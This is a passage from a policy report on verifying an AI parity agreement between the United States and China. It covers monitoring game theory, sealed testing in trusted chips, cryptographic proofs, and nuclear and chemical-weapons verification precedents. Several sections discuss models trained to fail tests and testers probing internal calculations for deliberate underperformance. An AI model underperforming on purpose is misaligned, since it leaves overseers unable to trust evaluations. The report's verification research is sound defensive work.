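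No single sign is likely to show whether a state is hiding a stronger model, so the agreement should specify what happens when several signs suggest that it is. A state that suspected its rival could request an inspection of a named site within a fixed number of days. Baker and colleagues noted that in nuclear non-proliferation, refusing to cooperate can count as evidence of a violation. It would be useful to treat refusals the same way here, but the agreement would have to limit how often a state could request inspections, or each side would use them to study the other's industry.

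### How long would a state have to respond?

Finding a hidden model helps only if there is time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other, that have paused development of better models but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes development, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, because it can no longer learn from a leader that is still advancing. In Gan's model, learning from the leader initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress, and this help shrinks as the gap closes.

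The leader has those 12 months to notice a secret programme and restart its own. This response window shrinks during the pause even if both sides comply. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster. The follower's catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 after two.

Gan then assigns each country a value for each outcome.

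| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Both countries prefer a mutual pause to a race, but each would do better still by advancing while the other waits. Monitoring has to remove that temptation. Let *m* be the average number of discoveries per month that monitoring would make of a secret programme, and *w* the response window in months. The chance of discovering the programme in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A cheater who is found out ends up in a race worth 1.0, while one who is not gets 3.2. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

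1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) + 3.2 × e^(−*mw*) ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to *mw* ≥ 0.383. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, and a mutual pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Together, the two conditions require a window of at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. With a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter cheating would reduce each country's payoff by more than the agreement adds. In Gan's main example, the follower's catch-up time falls below this minimum after 18.9 months.

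At the minimum level of monitoring, a cheater has a 32% chance of being discovered in time. This deters cheating in the sense that, with these values, a cheater would lose on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A cautious rival would probably want a much higher chance of detection.

The window also depends on how similar the two countries are. In the following cases, the follower is still six months behind, but relies more on its own research and less on learning from the leader. Research capacity is how much research a country's computing power supports.

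| Follower's research capacity (leader = 1) | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Monitoring needed at the start (main example = 1) | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (main example) | 12.0 | 1.0 | 18.9 |
| 0.27 | 9.1 | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| 0.42 | 7.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.71 | 6.0 | 2.0 | Never starts |
| 1.00 (equal computing power) | 4.4 | 2.7 | Never starts |

A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that much monitoring at the original cost. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months and the agreement could start.

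Two countries with equally good models have even less protection, because the first secret improvement puts the cheater ahead. The other country has time to respond only if a small lead is not decisive. Gan's agreement would hold for 12.4 months if gaining a decisive lead took 12 months of full-speed progress, but it would never start if six months were enough.

An undeclared model is a serious problem for parity. A lead endangers the state that is behind, but it gives the leading state time to discover and respond to a secret project. Parity removes both the danger and the time. The problem is worst under a ceiling that both states have reached, which closely resembles Gan's pause. Under a gap rule, both states may keep improving their models, so a cheater has to improve faster than its rival, unless the leader has reached the maximum allowed gap and is waiting for the other state to catch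 up.

The figures are illustrative. Gan took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and wrote that no evidence guided the values placed on survival and control. The model leaves out false alarms. It counts monitoring as a financial cost and omits the loss of security that Coe and Vaynman considered the main obstacle. It also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, although in Gan's simulation the original leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first.

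The threat to restart has to be believable too. In Gan's main example, a race is risky but survivable. Gan also tried the scenario's much higher risk of catastrophe, about 80% in a race. In that case, the leader at first preferred to keep waiting even after discovering a breach, so no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. Restarting became the better choice only after about six months of safety research.

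The relationship between warning time and monitoring is more reliable than any of the dates. If the warning time halves, monitors have to discover cheating twice as fast to deter it equally well. A slow response has a similar effect. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, Gan's main agreement would last 10.9 months instead of 18.9. Each state should therefore prepare its response in advance and know which of its laboratories could resume work quickly.

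China would probably ask for more advanced chips in return for accepting limits on its models, but those chips would also speed up any secret Chinese programme and leave the United States less time to respond. Inspectors should therefore be counting chips and interviewing staff before the extra chips arrive.

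## How could a model be tested without revealing its weights or the questions?

Even a state that declared all its models would hesitate to hand them over. A company that sent its weights to a rival's testers would give away the model, and testers who sent the company their questions would give away the test. A position paper, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), argues that current arrangements for outside testing protect these secrets poorly, especially the testers'.

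Scher and Thiergart give three conditions for a valid test: it must measure what it should, use the right model, and protect both sides' secrets. Good questions and thorough elicitation address only the first. The other two depend mostly on hardware, cryptography and physical access.

The problem mainly concerns closed American models, since testers can run the open-weight Chinese ones on their own servers. The United States would therefore face most of the risk of theft, while China would face most of the risk that the United States had tested the wrong model.

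### A test inside a sealed part of a chip

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a chip that runs approved code and encrypts its memory, so the machine's owner and operators can't read the data inside. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for testing AI models in a TEE. A parity test could adapt this protocol.

1. Both states examine the test software and approve it. Each computes its hash, the short string that changes if anyone alters the file.
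2. The TEE starts the software and creates two linked keys: a public one for encrypting data and a private one, which never leaves the TEE, for decrypting it. The chip then signs a statement containing the public key and the hash of the software that is running. It signs with a secret key of its own, which outsiders can check against the manufacturer's records.
3. Both states check the signature and the hash. If these are correct, the developer encrypts the model's weights, the joint panel encrypts the test items, and both send their files to the TEE.
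4. The TEE decrypts the files and runs the model on the items. It does this in a sandbox, a walled-off area that stops hidden code in the model or the test from interfering with the rest of the system.
5. The chip signs a certificate that links the score to the hashes of the weights, the test software and the items. Only this certificate leaves the TEE, and it goes into a public log.
6. When the developer later puts the model to work, the chips that run it compute its hash again. An inspector compares this with the hash on the certificate.

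Besides encrypting its inputs, the test has to limit its output. A score on 400 questions has only 401 possible values, so it contains less than nine bits of information, whereas a leading model's weights take up trillions of bits. Even a list of which answers were right would take only 400 bits, but it would show each state which of its own questions the rival's model got wrong. The approved software should therefore release only total scores.

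### What a matching hash proves

If the two hashes match, the developer is using the weights and code that took the test, because nobody can feasibly construct a different model with the same hash. But a company could run one model and report the hash of another, so the model in use also has to run in TEEs, or inspectors have to compute its hash themselves. The test needs only a small cluster, but this check would extend to every data centre that uses the model.

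A match does not show whether the state has a stronger model that it did not submit for testing, whether the testers brought out the model's full abilities, or where the weights came from. Scher and Thiergart suggested linking the weights to a declared training run by repeating the last part of the training and comparing the resulting weights with those in use.

Hashes also fail when a developer changes a model slightly. They show only whether two files are identical, so changing one weight in a trillion gives a completely different hash, just as replacing the whole model would. Developers constantly compress, fine-tune and repair their models, so a rule requiring an exact match would mean a new test after each change.

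A signed audit trail could show that one model came from another through a few stated steps. It works like the version histories that programmers keep, with a cryptographic signature on each change. Schnabl and colleagues built one such step into their protocol, in which a trusted execution environment (TEE) takes in the original model, compresses it and signs a certificate linking the hashes of the two versions. An outsider then knows that an approved program produced the compressed version.

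The trail shows what a developer did to a model, but not how much that changed its performance. In tests by Schnabl and colleagues, a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 51.4% on MMLU, a set of academic questions, while the uncompressed version scored 58.9%. The compressed version also had less room for text, which explains some of the difference. The 7.5-point gap would still exceed a 5-point parity band. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour more than compression does while altering few of its weights. A treaty could allow certain routine changes without a full test, but it should require at least a short test after each one.

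### What the prototypes have achieved

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated how feasible various methods were against a well-resourced state and how long they would take to develop.

| Method | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports its own results | High | Less than 1 year |
| Signed audit trail | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Test in a TEE | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Matching hashes from TEEs | Medium | 1–4 years |
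| Data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |

The easiest method is for each rival to report its own results, but Scher and Thiergart thought such reports would inspire very little confidence on their own.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an early trial of sealed testing that Anthropic and UK AISI ran in 2024. The trial involved no real secrets, as it used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and part of a public biology dataset. OpenMined is a nonprofit that develops PySyft, the software that coordinated the trial.

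Schnabl and colleagues ran a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, in a TEE that had an ordinary processor but no AI chip. The model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an unprotected AI chip, and each token cost about 48 times as much. At those speeds, writing 300,000 tokens would take 45 hours instead of 25 minutes. Most of the overhead came from the ordinary processor, and they expected a version with AI chips to cut it to about five times.

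Sealing an AI chip can slow it down much less than that. Song (2026) cites measurements in *FlashProve-Next* in which sealing slowed Nvidia's H100 by 2.9% when it handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one at a time.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trial in which both sides had real secrets to protect (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Two testers, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the research institute AVERI, ran unpublished prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed Google model, inside sealed AI chips. This setup hid the weights from the testers and the prompts from Google.

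The test came 21 months after Scher and Thiergart's estimate of one to four years, so their forecast looks reasonable for friendly parties and a lightweight model. Rivals would need stronger assurance, because Google owned both the model and the cloud service on which the test ran. A Chinese tester would have had to trust Google's machines to expose any cheating by Google.

Model size is also a problem, because a parity agreement would concern the largest models. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 specialists that May, describes current TEEs as generally unsuitable for models whose weights fill several terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 2-terabyte model needs at least 25 of them, and the protection has to cover the connections between the chips as well as the chips themselves.

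### Whose chip would both sides trust?

A sealed test depends on the chip's secret signing key, because anyone with a copy could sign a certificate for a test that never happened. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips. Chinese officials could suspect it of keeping copies of the keys or building in a hidden way to read the chip's memory, and could worry that the US government would order it to cooperate. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied the allegation. American officials would have the same doubts about a chip from Huawei.

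The other danger is the machine's owner, who has physical access to it and can take as long as necessary to attack it. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that current trusted execution environments typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Scher and Thiergart wrote that AI chips had not had enough real-world testing for anyone to be confident in their security. Baker and colleagues think states might have to replace insecure chips altogether.

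One response is to run the test twice, once on each side's hardware. Schnabl and colleagues pointed out that this makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe. Suppose each type of chip has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that a rival can exploit, and the flaws are independent. The rival then has a 1% chance of being able to forge a consistent result, which requires defeating both chips, but a 19% chance of being able to steal the weights, which requires defeating only one. The trade-off is worthwhile for questions that the states will use once and then discard, but not for weights that cost billions of dollars to produce.

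The more ambitious response is to build hardware that both states have checked. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which Aarne and Petrie proposed using to keep a balance of power. It has two main parts. A guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything else, where it can inspect and encrypt all data that passes. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the processor and the chip. If someone tries to open it, the device wipes its secret keys, and it could also disable the AI chip permanently.

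The design would be public, and experts from both states would review it. Inspectors would then take apart a random sample of finished devices to check that they match the design. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 devices and secretly alters 11 of them. If the states choose 64 at random for the test cluster, the cluster has a 52% chance of containing at least one altered device. But if inspectors first take apart 300 devices chosen at random, they have a 98% chance of finding an altered one. This assumes that they recognise every alteration they see, which is difficult. Baker and colleagues listed checking a scanned chip against its published design as an unsolved research problem.

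Petrie and colleagues suggested that FlexHEGs could require regular tests during training and stop the training if a model exceeded a limit, which an occasional test can't do. That would partly answer the objection that a ceiling based on test scores detects a dangerous model only after someone has built it. But a device that can stop training gives power to whoever writes its rules. Petrie and colleagues considered requiring several states to approve each change to the rules, or limiting the devices to checking claims, without the ability to block anything. Rivals would find the second option much easier to accept.

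No such devices are ready. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues expected a very high standard of physical security to take several years. Early versions might rely on locks, seals and cameras that people check in person.

### A guarded building, or a seat beside the engineers

A jointly trusted data centre would use physical security in place of some of this technology. Both states would inspect the building, monitor what goes in and out, and agree on who works there. It could be fairly small, since a few hundred chips could run several copies of a large model. Staff could live on site with little outside contact. The outgoing connection could be extremely slow, because scores take up almost no space. At 1,000 bits per second, copying a 2-terabyte model would take about 500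 years.

The developer would still have to bring its weights to a building that it did not fully control, and a single theft there could expose the entire model. Testers would also need the hash comparison to check that the developer had brought the right model. But the tests would run at nearly full speed, and neither state would have to rely completely on the other's chips.

The quickest option is for inspectors to sit beside the developer's staff during a test, which requires no special hardware. But it is hard to decide how much access inspectors should have. If they see only a screen, the answers could come from a different model. If they can examine the code and machines closely enough to rule that out, they will also learn how the company builds and runs its models. In either case, the staff will see the questions. Inspectors would therefore suit a first agreement with modest aims,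 or serve as a backup when sealed hardware fails.

Testers could save time by rerunning only a random sample of the test items after the developer had run them all and recorded the answers. If the developer had falsified 50 of 500 answers, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The testers would need only 6% of the computing required for the full test, but they would still need a secure place to run the model, and the developer would have seen every question.

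Small differences in rounding make it harder to check a result by rerunning the test. AI chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, for example when they add numbers in a different order, and one changed token can alter the rest of an answer. A developer that reported false results could therefore blame the mismatch on rounding. MIRI's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that software that simulates the chip can reproduce the rounding exactly. Reruns of honestly reported tests should then match to the last bit, so rounding would no longer explain a mismatch. Rerunning a test still wouldn't reveal that a developer had trained the model to do badly, because those results would match too.

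### Proof without trusted hardware

Cryptography makes it possible to check that an answer came from a particular model without trusting anyone's chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which fixes them much as a hash does. It then runs the model on a question and produces a mathematical proof that those weights gave that answer. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer. If it is a zero-knowledge proof, the checker learns nothing else about the weights.

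Such proofs used to be far too slow for large models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) introduced a faster system and tested it on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight Chinese model with 32 billion parameters. A proof for 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one AI chip and cost about 6 cents. At that rate, proofs for a 400-item test with short answers would take about ten hours and cost $26. Producing a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but the cost is affordable for a test held twice a year.

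Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculated that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Solberg therefore intended the system for open-weight models, which rival testers can already run. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights. Solberg reported that it can handle a 400-billion-parameter model, but only on passages of 1,024 tokens. According to Song, it needs about 72 times as much computing as processing the same text normally.

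The short passages that cryptographic proofs can cover are a serious limitation. Sable has proved sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, but the simulated cyberattacks that best separate today's leading models run to tens of millions of tokens. Proofs could therefore cover a mathematics test long before they could cover a hacking test.

The proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one the developer runs. Developers run their models with rounded decimals, but these proof systems need exact whole numbers, so the proofs are of answers from a whole-number copy. Sable's copy of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The effect on scores can be small. Copies of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two benchmarks. A treaty could allow for an error of that size, or require both states to submit whole-number copies for testing.

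A proof takes less computation if it checks only a sample of the model's calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that records a 7-billion-parameter model's calculation in about 6 milliseconds, while a full proof with an older system took 388 seconds. However, each proof includes some of the model's weights. Song designed a sampling method that hides the weights and checks the model as developers actually run it, with its usual rounding. At the method's default settings, a company could replace almost half the tokens in every answer and still pass. That may be enough to catch a company that secretly serves customers a cheaper model. It would not stop a state from deliberately lowering its score, because changing one digit can spoil a mathematics answer.

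Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof would hide only the weights, because the developer has to see the questions to run the model on them. The sealed lottery described earlier would limit the harm from this disclosure, because both states freeze their models before the draw, and the proof would stop the developer from substituting answers from a person or another model. The testers should also choose the random numbers the model uses to pick its words, as Sable allows. Otherwise, the developer could rerun each question until it got the answer it wanted. Even with these safeguards, the developer would learn what kind of questions to expect next time.

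### When testers need to change the model or look inside it

A sealed chip works best when both sides can approve the whole test in advance. This is rarely possible with thorough elicitation, because testers try a prompt, study what went wrong, adjust the scaffold and try again. They may also fine-tune the model to recover an ability that its developer has suppressed, or examine its internal calculations for signs that it is underperforming on purpose. Each new step needs new code, which the developer would have to check for attempts to steal the weights.

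Any intermediate result could leak information about the model. A final score reveals almost nothing about a model's design, but a record of its internal calculations can reveal the number of layers, how they connect and something about the weights. If the developer blocks these records, the testers can't see what their tests are doing. Fine-tuning raises practical problems too. It usually needs more memory than running the model, and it creates a new model with a new hash, which the audit trail has to connect to the original.

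For such work, Scher and Thiergart preferred inspectors in a jointly trusted data centre. They also suggested an "evaluations bot", an AI system that the two countries would build together to run the experiments without passing on the information it accessed. It could fine-tune the model a hundred times and report only the best score. But each state would have to be sure the other had not hidden instructions in the bot, and the bot would have to be skilled enough to find what human experts would find.

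Until such a bot exists, the states could split the work between two places. In the guarded data centre, inspectors would use practice questions to look for the best setup, then freeze the chosen version and record its hash. The sealed hardware would run that version once on the secret questions. Developers would have to accept that a few foreign experts would learn something about their models, but those experts would never see the secret questions, and the weights would never leave the building.

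## Who would run and certify the tests?

Secure hardware can protect a test, but someone still has to run it, certify the result and handle any dispute over it. The closest precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Both countries said they had kept to the limit since 1976, but through most of the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking it. The accusation depended largely on one disputed number in a formula.

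### How a disputed constant became a charge of cheating

American inspectors could not visit Soviet test sites, so analysts estimated an explosion's yield, the energy it released, from the shaking it caused thousands of kilometres away. They measured P waves, the first seismic waves to arrive, and calculated a magnitude:

*m* = log₁₀(*A*/*T*) + *C*

Here *A* is the size of the largest wave in nanometres, *T* is the length of one cycle in seconds, and *C* corrects for distance. A second formula, fitted to explosions of known size, converted magnitude into yield. The US government kept its version secret, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published one for large explosions at the Nevada test site:

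log₁₀ *Y* = 1.25*m* − 4.95

*Y* is the yield in kilotons, so a magnitude of 5.7 means 150 kilotons.

Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens P waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is cooler and lets more of the wave through, so the same bomb produces a higher magnitude there. To use the Nevada formula for Soviet tests, analysts had to subtract an offset, *b*, from the magnitude:

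log₁₀ *Y* = 1.25(*m* − *b*) − 4.95

Evernden and Marsh put the offset for Semipalatinsk at 0.45. The US government adopted 0.2 in 1977. Magnitude is logarithmic, so even an error of 0.1 in the offset changes the estimated yield by a third, and an error of 0.25 doubles it. The table shows the yield that different offsets would give for a 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk if 0.45 is correct.

| Offset subtracted | Apparent yield (kilotons) |
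|---|---|
| None | 550 |
| 0.20 | 310 |
| 0.35 | 200 |
| 0.45 | 150 |

American scientists had good reason to expect this problem. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for a 1965 American explosion in Alaska that was really 80. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel unanimously accepted that estimates for Soviet tests needed a correction. To avoid underestimating the tests and missing a violation, it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, which made false accusations more likely.

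Critics of the treaty considered the correction deceptive. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration introduced the correction to avoid confronting Moscow, and that tests of about 300 kilotons counted as legal as a result. This suspicion was understandable, because the government changed its method only after the first apparent violations.

Later evidence mostly supported the Soviet Union. Evernden and Marsh compared the P waves with surface waves, which the hot rock barely affects. With an offset of 0.45, the two methods roughly agreed, although the five largest tests still averaged about 175 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) included calculations with a different calibration, in which the six largest tests in Kazakhstan averaged about 150 kilotons. It also noted that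 if a country tests exactly at the limit, about half the readings will be above it. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit as Soviet ones.

The two countries could have settled the offset much earlier by exchanging the true yields of a few explosions. The 1974 treaty provided for this, but only after ratification. Several US senators were reluctant to ratify it because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately, so the data that might have reassured them did not arrive until June 1988.

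### Each side's instruments at the other's site

The Joint Verification Experiment broke the deadlock. The American and Soviet governments agreed to explode one bomb in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, with scientists from both countries measuring each. The Nevada test was on August 17, 1988, and the Soviet test was in September. In a statement on the day of the Nevada test, the Reagan administration said it hoped the experiment would persuade Moscow to accept CORRTEX, an American method that measures yield on site (Reagan Library, 1988). Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield.

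Van der Vink and Paine cite press reports that CORRTEX measured the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit, while distant Soviet seismic stations measured it at 140, the planned yield. Neither government called the test a violation, since CORRTEX had a claimed error of up to 30%. The experiment failed to prove the American method superior, and it showed both governments that a legal test could produce a reading over the limit.

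It also gave each side new data. An American participant said in the Los Angeles Times article *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* that rock cores from the Soviet site were the first Soviet geological data the Americans had seen. The Nevada test cost $25 million. Two years later, the governments finished a new verification protocol, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990.

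The protocol, which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces, is unusually detailed about who controls what. After an explosion, the visiting team makes two identical copies of its measurements. The host picks one, and the other is the only data the visitors keep. Because the visitors don't know which copy the host will choose, they can't give it a doctored one. Before the test, both sides put their seals on the recording room whenever the visitors leave it. The host's staff take the photographs, but the visitors decide what to photograph and can demand another picture. The host also supplies a device, from a list both sides have approved, that blocks any signal unrelated to yield.

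Each of these rules would be useful in an AI test. Two governments could receive identical records of the scores and both put their seals on the test machines, and the host could block any output except the agreed result.

### Where nuclear tests and AI tests differ

Scientists with access to the site can analyse an explosion's radioactive debris and find its true yield to within about 10%, so the argument over the offset had a right answer. General ability has no such independent measure to show who is right if American testers consistently rate a model 50 points higher than Chinese testers do.

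A calibration of a test site lasts for decades because geology changes very slowly, but a calibration of AI testers might last for one generation of models. The next generation may respond differently to the same prompts and scaffold.

Hiding is also much easier with AI than with nuclear tests. Seismic stations around the world readily detect a 150-kiloton explosion. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that a country could fully muffle a test of no more than about 10 kilotons by setting it off in a large underground cavity. A country also couldn't count on measurement error to hide a larger test. With the error that officials usually quoted, a 300-kiloton test had only a 1 in 40 chance of registering as 150 kilotons or less. With AI, a state can get a low score without relying on measurement error by training its model to fail the test.

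The nuclear limit was also less demanding than it sounds, because the treaty took effect almost two years after it was signed. In the meantime, the United States tested new weapons at roughly two to seven times the limit. A ceiling on AI with a delayed start would encourage a similar rush before it took effect.

Benchmark tests can also have a constant offset. When CAISI left out the prompt that Z.ai recommended, GLM-5.2 scored lower in mathematics. An error like that pushes every score in the same direction, so adding test items makes the result look more precise without making it more accurate. The two states would have to identify such offsets before the first official finding, because once one government has accused the other, any correction looks like a favour to the accused.

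### How chemical weapons laboratories earn their status

The treaty on nuclear tests relied on the two rivals' own experts. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 instead has an independent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which sends samples to designated national laboratories. These laboratories, including some in the United States and China, have shown that they can reliably detect traces of chemical weapons.

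Laboratories must keep proving their competence through proficiency tests. The organisers send every laboratory the same samples, some of which contain chemicals that only the organisers know about, and the laboratories have about two weeks to identify them. To stay on the approved list, a laboratory must enter at least once a year and get at least two As and a B in its last three tests. A laboratory fails if it reports a chemical that isn't there, because in a real case that mistake could lead to a false accusation against a country.

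When inspectors take a sample in a real case, the inspected state can keep part of it. If the sample has to leave the site, at least two designated laboratories analyse it. The OPCW sends it with control samples, some clean and others containing a known chemical. The laboratories don't know which is which, so their results are likely to reveal carelessness or bias.

AI testers could adopt most of this. Organisers could send ten laboratories the same open-weight model under a false name. They could also include an older model as the equivalent of a clean sample, and one with a deliberately suppressed skill to see who recovers it. Other fields often score numerical proficiency tests with a *z*-score:

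*z* = (laboratory's result − accepted value) / expected spread

Suppose the accepted rating for a model is 1,000 points and good laboratories usually differ from it by about 15. A laboratory that reports 950 has a *z*-score of −3.3. By the usual convention, a score beyond ±3 is a failure, so this laboratory would have to find its mistake before it could test for the treaty.

The weak point is the accepted value against which the laboratories' results are checked. Chemists know this value because they prepared the sample, but nobody builds a known amount of general ability into a model. If the organisers used the laboratories' average instead, laboratories that all shared the same blind spot would pass. The models with a deliberately suppressed skill help, because the organisers know how well each model performed before they weakened it.

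Splitting a sample between laboratories is also riskier with AI than with soil. A copy of a model is identical to the original, whereas two scoops of soil can differ, but each extra copy gives thieves another chance to steal the weights. The laboratories' staff should therefore take turns testing the model at the guarded data centre instead of each laboratory receiving a copy.

Governments can exploit even a careful testing procedure in a political dispute. After the Novichok poisoning in Salisbury in 2018, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said a Swiss laboratory had found a different substance, the incapacitating agent BZ. The OPCW replied that it had put a chemical used to make BZ into a control sample to check the laboratories' work. An AI testing body could prepare for such claims by publishing a hash of its list of controls before testing starts. It could then release the list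 to show that it had planned the control in advance.

### The bodies that test AI today

CAISI has the most relevant experience in the US government, but little authority. It can't license or block a model, and it tests unreleased American models only with their developers' consent. The Asia Society Center for China Analysis' *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test advanced models are not the people who can make decisions.

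An American executive order of June 2026 added a classified process for assessing models' cyber abilities, led by national security agencies with help from CAISI. Developers can choose to give the government access up to 30 days before release. The process may improve Washington's knowledge of American models, but it makes a joint test harder because American officials can't show a classified benchmark to a Chinese tester.

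China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can keep a chatbot off the market, but the Asia Society found that no Chinese body has clear authority to evaluate the risks of advanced models. China's nearest counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions. The association does no testing itself, but some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American export blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner for an American agency.

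A Chinese official who wanted to accept a joint test would have to decide who should run it. The Asia Society expected the dialogue with Washington to push China towards giving a few institutions a clearer mandate.

The UK's AISI is the strongest candidate outside the two countries. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says it is widely regarded as the most capable government body of its kind. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published within a week of the model's release, which is a useful precedent for speed. But Britain is an American ally, and no Chinese government body took part, so the test is a poor precedent for neutrality.

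The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 under another name and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its first joint test, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could affect the results. Later joint tests covered several languages and then AI agents.

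Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a verdict from a body aligned with the other. China is not a member of the network, most of the members are American allies, and some Americans want to use it against Chinese companies. An article in Just Security recommends that the network's closest members jointly assess Chinese models, partly because Beijing would find it harder to dismiss the resulting restrictions as American protectionism. China has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai.

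### Money, pressure and results that stay in a drawer

CAISI's recent history shows how easily a government can interfere with its own testers. The Just Security article, by an official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, gives a first-hand account of CAISI testing DeepSeek-R1 within a week of the model's release in January 2025. The results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because the department's leaders could not decide what to do with them.

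CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026, the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The Asia Society cites a report that officials told CAISI in June to pause publishing its evaluations, though CAISI published results on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on August 13, 2026, demanding to know why CAISI had lost two leaders and whether officials had blocked its reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). His main complaint was that CAISI had stopped publishing findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which is a separate matter from the accuracy of its capability scores. Khanna also belongs to the opposition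 and relied largely on press reports. But a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask what would happen to a score that embarrassed the White House.

Van der Vink and Paine found a similar conflict of interest in the 1980s. The American institutions that judged whether anyone could verify limits on nuclear testing opposed tighter limits, so they had good reason to emphasise every uncertainty. An agency that wants to keep America's AI lead would have the same reason to judge a parity test unreliable, while a Chinese agency that wanted more chips would have a reason to judge it reliable.

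A treaty could reduce these pressures with a few procedural rules. Testers would serve fixed terms, so that nobody could remove them after an unwelcome result. Both governments would pay their shares several years in advance. They would receive the scores at the same time, without a minister having to approve the release. The cost would be small by the standards of AI. Just Security estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust CAISI that regularly tested Chinese models.

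### Four ways to run the tests

Two rivals could test each other directly, create a joint commission, hire laboratories in third countries or set up an international agency.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the testers | Who sees raw results | Who certifies the score | Who settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state tests the other | Each government appoints its own | Both states, with identical copies | Each state issues its own finding | Nobody; the states negotiate |
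| Joint commission | Both governments, in equal numbers | Only the commission's panel | The commission | The commission, or a default rule if it is split |
| Third-country laboratories | A lottery, from a list both states approve | The chosen laboratories | The laboratories, using their median score | A further laboratory |
| International agency | A director whom member states elect | The agency's testers | The director | A council of member states |

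**Each state tests the other's AI models.** This option follows the precedent of nuclear testing. It is the quickest to set up, and each side has a strong reason to bring out the full ability of the other's models. But sharing the raw results is riskier than it was with nuclear explosions, because AI test results expose a model's weaknesses.

Differences between the testers can also distort the gap. In the following hypothetical results, the Chinese team gets 50 more points than the American team from every model.

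| | American testers | Chinese testers |
|---|---|---|
| American model | 1,250 | 1,300 |
| Chinese model | 1,080 | 1,130 |

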